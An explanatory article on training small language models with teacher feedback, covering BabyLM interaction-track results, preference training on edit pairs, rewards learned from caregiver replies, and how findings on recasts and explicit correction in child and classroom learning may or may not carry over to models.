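The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the amount a child hears. In 2025 it added an interaction track, in which a larger model could act as teacher. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a baseline that learned from corrections. A GPT-2 student read the first 256 tokens of a passage and wrote a continuation, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then revised for grammar, coherence and relevance.

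The student trained on the corrected passages for seven epochs (passes through the data) with the ordinary next-word loss. It then trained for two epochs on edit pairs with SimPO, a method similar to direct preference optimization (DPO) that needs no reference model. This cycle ran 20 times, with new passages each time. The table compares the result with other entries and baselines. "Human-likeness" covers measures such as how well a model predicts people's reading times and the past tenses they give to made-up verbs.

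| Model | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, next-word training only | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 with corrections | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2 with scores for stories (track winner) | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, best version, no teacher | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |

Corrections improved human-likeness but slightly lowered the language score. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, accuracy was 72.2% with corrections and 74.9% without. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correction, because Llama, rather than a human author, wrote up to half of each corrected passage. In the first round, the student's continuations must also have been close to gibberish, so Llama would have had to invent much of the text rather than correct it.

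The winning entry, *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), trained a student model with scores instead of corrections. Llama scored the student's stories from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity, and the training rewarded high scores and longer stories. This raised the student's accuracy at keeping track of objects in a text from 30.3% to 33.1%, but left its accuracy on BLiMP unchanged at 77.5%. The student had beaten the correction baseline on BLiMP before it received any scores, so the entry's narrow win is not evidence that models learn more from scores than from corrections.

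Mayer Martins and colleagues also found that less than a million words of input during this stage improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of ordinary training. But the student model generated about 20 million words of stories in the process, and the model that gave the rewards also measured the improvement.

Another entry, *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025), used DPO on 18,000 exchanges between caregivers and children. The preferred text was the child's real reply, and the dispreferred text was a random reply from elsewhere. The model became better at picking the real reply (68.4%, up from 64.3%), but its grammar didn't improve. The pairs taught it what fits a conversation rather than what is correct, because the random replies weren't errors the model had made. Reinforcement learning with four other rewards made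 it slightly worse at picking the real reply.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the interaction track would merge into the main tracks. Few teams had entered it, and none of their models had beaten the main-track models. The organisers kept the correction baseline. The teacher's words count toward the 100-million-word limit, so feedback has to be more useful than the ordinary text it displaces.

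### Rewards learned from parents' replies

Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used real replies from parents. They trained small GPT-2-style models on speech addressed to children. They then used recorded conversations to train reward models that predict, from a child's utterance alone, what kind of reply it would draw. Reinforcement learning rewarded the language models for utterances likely to draw a chosen kind of reply, and a classifier then judged the grammar of new utterances. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of a grammatical utterance for models first trained on one million or ten million words.

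| What the reward favoured | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| No request for clarification, such as "what?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| An acknowledgement, such as "okay" | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| A warm reply | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| A reply close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The result for clarification requests agrees with an earlier study by the same group, *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*. None of the rewards reliably improved accuracy on BLiMP or on a similar test with children's vocabulary, but an artificial reward that targeted grammatical errors improved both the models' utterances and their test scores. The training method can therefore teach grammar if the signal is precise enough.

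The result in the last row may come from turning recasts into scores. A parent who hears "she winned it" may answer "yes, she won it", which stays very close to the child's meaning. Liu and colleagues suspect that such recasts led the reward model to favour ungrammatical utterances, in which case training rewarded the errors that parents were correcting. They haven't tested this explanation.

### The comparison nobody has made

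None of these experiments compares recasts, explicit corrections and rankings of the same errors, and no published experiment seems to. *Concept Tokens* (2026) distinguishes recasts from explicit corrections, but only in the replies of a model acting as a tutor. Berger and colleagues trained models on the same post-edits with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with preference losses, which covers recasts and explicit corrections but not rankings.

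To test directly whether classroom findings apply to language models, researchers could take one set of faulty outputs and train copies of the same model on the corrected texts alone, on edit pairs, or on rankings of two attempts. They would then test each copy on new inputs likely to produce the same errors. Until someone runs this test, the argument for applying classroom findings to models depends on how similarly students and models learn.

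### Unnoticed recasts and diluted updates

Learners can miss the correction in a recast, which repeats what they said with the error fixed, because they take it for agreement. This can't happen in supervised fine-tuning, so the simplest argument that models need explicit correction, which is that learners need it, doesn't hold.

However, a correction can also have little influence on training when it is a small part of a long text. In the ten-word sentence about Marie Curie's Nobel Prize, SFT pushed the score of "Physics" up by 0.7 and the scores of the other nine words up by 0.05 each, or 0.45 in total. If the same correction appeared in a 200-word answer and the other 199 words still received 0.05 each, they would receive about 10 in total, and "Physics" would account for only 7% of the overall push. These totals don't measure learning, since pushes on different words can reinforce or oppose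 each other.

This may be why Yakovleva and colleagues got much better results when they limited SFT to the corrected words. Sachs and Polio's learners also did better when corrections were marked, but the two results may have different causes. Marks show a learner where to look, while limiting the loss to the corrected words removes updates that compete with the correction.

### Saxton's contrast theory and edit pairs

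In 1997 the psychologist Matthew Saxton proposed contrast theory, which holds that a correct form can also be negative evidence if it comes directly after a child's error. For example, a child says "she winned it" and a parent replies "she won it". Both sentences mean the same thing, so the child can see that the parent used "won" where the child used "winned", and has a reason to drop "winned". Hearing "won" at some other time shows only that the word exists.

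Saxton's experiment with five-year-olds supported the hypothesis but measured only immediate effects. Saxton, Backley and Gallaway (2005) looked for later effects in the everyday conversations of 12 two-year-olds, recorded twice, 12 weeks apart. Corrective replies were associated with later improvement in some of the 13 kinds of error they studied. This is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment's, because the researchers only observed the parents' replies and didn't control them.

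If contrast theory is right, a recast resembles an edit pair because both contrast the correct form with the error. SFT on the corrected text is more like hearing "won" in ordinary conversation. In that case, matching SFT with recasts and edit pairs with explicit correction is too simple.

When a parent repeats a child's sentence with the error corrected, the child has to work out from the order of the two sentences that the second is better, whereas in an edit pair the better text is labeled. The child also hears one sentence after the other, while in DPO the model processes the two texts separately and only the loss compares their probabilities. The parent responds to an error the child has just made, but a stored edit pair may contain an error the current model would no longer make.

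Contrast theory also concerns young children learning their first language. Leeman's university students learned as much from emphasised examples of Spanish agreement as from recasts, which suggests that adults don't always need the contrast between an error and the right form. To test the theory on a language model, researchers could train one copy on conversations in which the right form follows the error, and another on the same sentences in a different order. If the theory is right, the first copy should make fewer of those errors.

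### Repair and recurring errors

*Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a study of language models as language teachers, also warns that when learners correct an error immediately after feedback, it is hard to tell whether they have acquired the correct form. For a language model, the closest equivalent to repeating a teacher's corrected version of a sentence is assigning a higher probability to the corrected text it trained on, which is equally weak evidence of acquisition.

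A better measure is whether the error returns on new inputs. Berger and colleagues did something similar for company terminology by checking how often the model repeated the original system's mistakes. This measure is closer to a language learner's delayed posttest than to uptake. It is also easier to apply to models than to learners, because researchers can test a frozen copy of a model on thousands of sentences without teaching it anything.

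Even then, the result can depend on the test. Liu and colleagues found that their models wrote more grammatically but were no better at assigning the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. They point out that the standard tests overlap only partly with the errors children make, so the models may have improved on grammar that the tests don't cover. The models may also just have learned to stick to kinds of sentence they rarely get wrong.

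### Finding the correction oneself

A teacher's prompt gives learners a chance to retrieve the right form. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) gives a similar reason for preferring hints in written feedback, which is that the feedback aims to develop the learner's skill over several attempts. The closest procedure for a model is to point out a fault, have the model revise its answer, and train it on the revision, as in the study of marked text spans.

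A model benefits less than a student from trying to revise its own answer. Revising an answer doesn't change the model's parameters, so any improvement ends with the conversation unless training follows. If it does, the SFT loss for a given text is the same whether the model or a person wrote it. A model may still learn more easily from its own revision, but because the wording is familiar, not because the model searched for it.

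Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* that large language models often struggle to learn from corrective feedback in conversation and rarely ask for it. Cook and colleagues fine-tune models in simulated lessons to do both. This trains an ability to use feedback that teachers can usually assume human learners already have.

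In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, student models learned common words faster with trials and demonstrations than with demonstrations alone. Producing answers may itself have helped, but the trials also gave reinforcement learning low-scoring texts to compare with the teacher's, and the benefit could have come from that contrast instead.

Language models resemble human learners more closely in their need for prior knowledge. A learner who hears only that an answer is wrong needs another answer to try. Similarly, reinforcement learning can reward good text only if the model sometimes writes it. In the storytelling experiment, a student model that had trained on 20 million words scored close to zero throughout, while those that had trained on 90 million or 200 million improved the most. Liu and colleagues likewise found consistent effects only in models that had first trained on at least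 a million words. A correction supplies text the model could not have written, so it might help a weak student more than a score would, but neither study gave its weakest models corrections.
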